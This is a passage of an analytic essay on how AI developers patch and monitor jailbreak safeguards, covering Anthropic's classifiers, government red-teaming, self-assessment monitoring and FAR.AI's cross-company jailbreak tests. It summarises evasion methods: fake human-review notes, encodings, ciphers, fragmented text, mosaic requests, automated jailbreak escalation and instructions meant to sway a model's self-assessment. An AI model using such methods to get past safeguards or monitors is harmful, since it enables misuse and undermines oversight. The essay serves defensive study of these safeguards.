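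Dividing the prompts by date makes this a better test than a random split, because the classifier had to handle attacks that came later than any it had learned from. But the later attacks were written to beat the old classifier, not the new one, so the test shows how much later attacks resembled earlier ones rather than how quickly attackers would find a way around the repair. The repair also raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, an increase Anthropic hoped to reverse by training on more harmless biology.

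A second comparison also used known attacks, which had obtained substantial detail during earlier bounty testing. The old prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the classifiers intended for release blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters.

From all this, Anthropic predicted that an effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak stays open until Anthropic repairs it, and no two are open at once, the share of days with one open is

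days to notice and repair / days between new jailbreaks

A five-day repair would therefore meet the prediction only if a new public jailbreak appeared no more often than once every 25 to 50 days. The four people who passed all eight levels of the public demo took about 50 hours on average, but the time between jailbreaks also depends on how many people are trying.

If a jailbreak is available one day in ten, an attacker could save up questions and ask them all on that day. Anthropic argues that a novice would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. It admits some uncertainty, since a person might get a good plan in a short session and carry it out later without help. Anthropic's plan gives much weaker protection in that case, because the repair would arrive after the attacker had finished with the model.

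### Which repairs followed which findings

Government researchers supplied some of the most useful attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the company's classifiers before and after release, and it links their findings to repairs.

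| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the material, could get text past early classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations so that the usual methods missed them | Restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised requests | Improved the detection of disguised content |
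| Harmful text, broken into harmless-looking pieces inside a longer passage, got through | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

Anthropic does not name the second repair, but it sounds like the exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. If so, an attack by a government team led to the most important change in the system's design.

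The institutes had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. Anthropic gave them unprotected versions of the model, details of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they attacked. With the scores, a tester can see whether a change to a prompt has brought it closer to passing the classifier, even when it is still blocked. These conditions are good for finding weaknesses, but the results are little evidence of how long an outsider would need. Anthropic also doesn't report success rates from before and after the repairs, so its account is better evidence of the order of events than of how well the repairs worked.

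### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safeguards

Other developers came to depend on similar systems. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examines four companies that say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards against misuse. These companies can no longer argue that their models are safe because the models lack dangerous capabilities, so their argument for safety now depends on the safeguards.

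OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out material about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. Anthropic's cascade of classifiers later divided the work similarly. OpenAI's first stage has an easier task because it only has to recognize a subject, but an attack that hides the subject would never reach the second stage.

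In the summer of 2026, an outside test by Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on two of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so it cannot show how much of the resistance came from the biology monitor.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published work on probes in January 2026, with Google DeepMind describing probes for Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* discusses the two together because both found that combining a probe with a classifier can reduce errors while using much less computation.

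Google's researchers faced a problem that arises in ordinary use, even without an attacker. Probes that worked on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and users paste in entire documents and collections of code. Suppose a prompt has 20,000 tokens, and 50 harmful ones score 8 while the rest score −4. The average score is about −3.97, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Acting on the highest score would catch the harmful part but cause many more false alarms. A probe that made one independent error per 10,000 harmless tokens would flag about 86% of harmless prompts of that length.

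The researchers designed new ways to combine the scores and found that they also needed more varied training data. Their results informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini. But six months later, Timm and colleagues found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The probe research focused on cyberattacks, so the probes may not have covered the other subjects in that test.

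### Noticing the attacks

Developers can fail to notice that a safeguard isn't running, as happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. This lasted from May 2025, when the safeguards first went into service, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged conversations.

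Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and had vetted many of them poorly. The lapse doesn't prove that anyone misused the models. Neither better classifiers nor faster retraining would have helped, because both rely on a record that did not exist. The fault was in the surrounding software, like the bug found in the first bounty program.

Anthropic's newest method of detecting misuse is self-assessment. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

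Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they do not account for misuse that both methods missed.

A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for blocking answers, given that Anthropic's production classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic, but it can be acceptable for choosing what to review. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Nobody could read all the flagged conversations with equal care, which is why the priority score matters.

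O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that when a model reports on itself, a prompt clever enough to get a harmful answer may also affect the model's judgment of that answer. A separate classifier has less context about the conversation, but it has not been responding to the attacker's prompts. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, and Anthropic does use self-assessment in addition to its other layers.

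Experience so far favors the method. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But they did not publish a description of it until October, so for most of that time attackers had no particular reason to try to fool it. Now that the description is public, some attackers will presumably add instructions about how Claude should assess the conversation, much as government testers fooled the early classifiers with false notes about human review.

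Monitoring now lets developers base repairs on real misuse as well as on the work of paid attackers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company can change the rewards used in training or adjust the standing instructions of models already in service when its checks turn up harmful answers. After publishing a report on misuse in September 2026, Anthropic told the Associated Press (2026) that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified and used the experience to strengthen its safeguards.

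Privacy limits this kind of monitoring. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, which makes it hard to recognize misuse spread across many requests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the company opened a public test of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks for such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. It could help against the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023, in which each request looks harmless by itself, but only if the attacker sends all of them through the same customer.

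### Comparing four companies

Timm and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much difference upkeep makes. Besides the specialist's 500 attacks, the team tested 1,000 that a program had assembled at random from 67 components, most of which came from published research and online communities. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

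The team estimated that an attacker using this method would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for the other two models at at least about $14,000. This figure is a statistical lower bound, not the price of any jailbreak FAR.AI found.

Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%. The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful answers that people recognized, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

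Some repairs seem to block the wording of a jailbreak without stopping the trick behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the well-known ones. Many of the underlying tricks still worked on Grok and Gemini in their new form. Similarly, in Peng and colleagues' earlier experiment, text patterns stopped the attacks they were written for but did much less against variants.

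The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 looks like a narrow repair. Ten of the specialist's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI may have strengthened its biological safeguards without improving those for other subjects, although the test shows only the outcome, not what xAI changed.

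FAR.AI also used the comparison to propose a Minimal Standard for safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered example of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. The group recommends filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal signals, and tests that combine several jailbreak techniques. It argues that the standard is fair on practical rather than theoretical grounds, because several developers already use these defenses and have described them publicly, so others can use them too.

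That makes the standard practical, but it only covers attacks somebody has thought to include. The first version omits adaptive attacks mainly because they would cost too much to run on this scale. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attackers and defenders develop new methods, so even the minimum will depend on a cycle of attack and repair.

Developers of open-weight models cannot maintain safeguards this way, because anyone can download the weights and keep an old copy indefinitely. *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI study, reports that an older jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and notes that the developer cannot patch copies already released. In November 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) compared models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the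 time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two stayed below 1%. Those gaps reflect differences in training as well as in filters, but only the closed models' developers can still address the failures.

### The demand for a model without jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government went beyond asking for repairs to safeguards. The Trump administration tried to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Claude Fable 5 voluntarily, but he refused, according to a Politico report summarized by Gertsen (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. By mid-June, export controls blocked access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

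White House officials then told Anthropic that it would have to make Fable completely jailbreak-proof before releasing it, according to Wired reporting cited in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026). Security experts replied that this was technically impossible. A year earlier, Anthropic had itself rejected the idea that its safeguards had to be 100% effective.

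The experts were right that no known method can show that a useful chatbot will resist every possible prompt. The published impossibility proofs do not settle the matter, because each depends on special assumptions. Red-teaming cannot establish such resistance either, because a longer search might find a jailbreak that a shorter one missed, as happened with Anthropic's first cascade. A company that accepted the government's condition therefore could not have proved that it had complied.

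The White House's concern was reasonable. If a model is dangerous enough, repairing its safeguards quickly is a poor defense against someone who needs only one successful conversation. Anthropic acknowledges in its plan that its protection is weaker against harms that require little help from the model. Since demanding a perfect filter would not produce one, developers would do better to address such harms by restricting who can use the model or withholding the capability altogether.

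In practice, the government accepted a repair to Fable 5's safeguards without a guarantee that they would hold. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on the model, and access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic said it had worked with regulators to strengthen its safety systems, which now included the new classifier (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

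Developers can make promises that others can check. They can commit to resisting a published set of attacks, as FAR.AI asks in its standard, or to repairing a reported jailbreak within a stated number of days. They can also publish how much skilled work it took to break their safeguards.

Even with a success rate of more than 99%, like the new classifier's, a filter could let a persistent attacker through. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and 100 blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention, but whether they do depends on the company's monitoring. A promise about the filter therefore means little unless the company also promises how soon it will notice a person who keeps trying.
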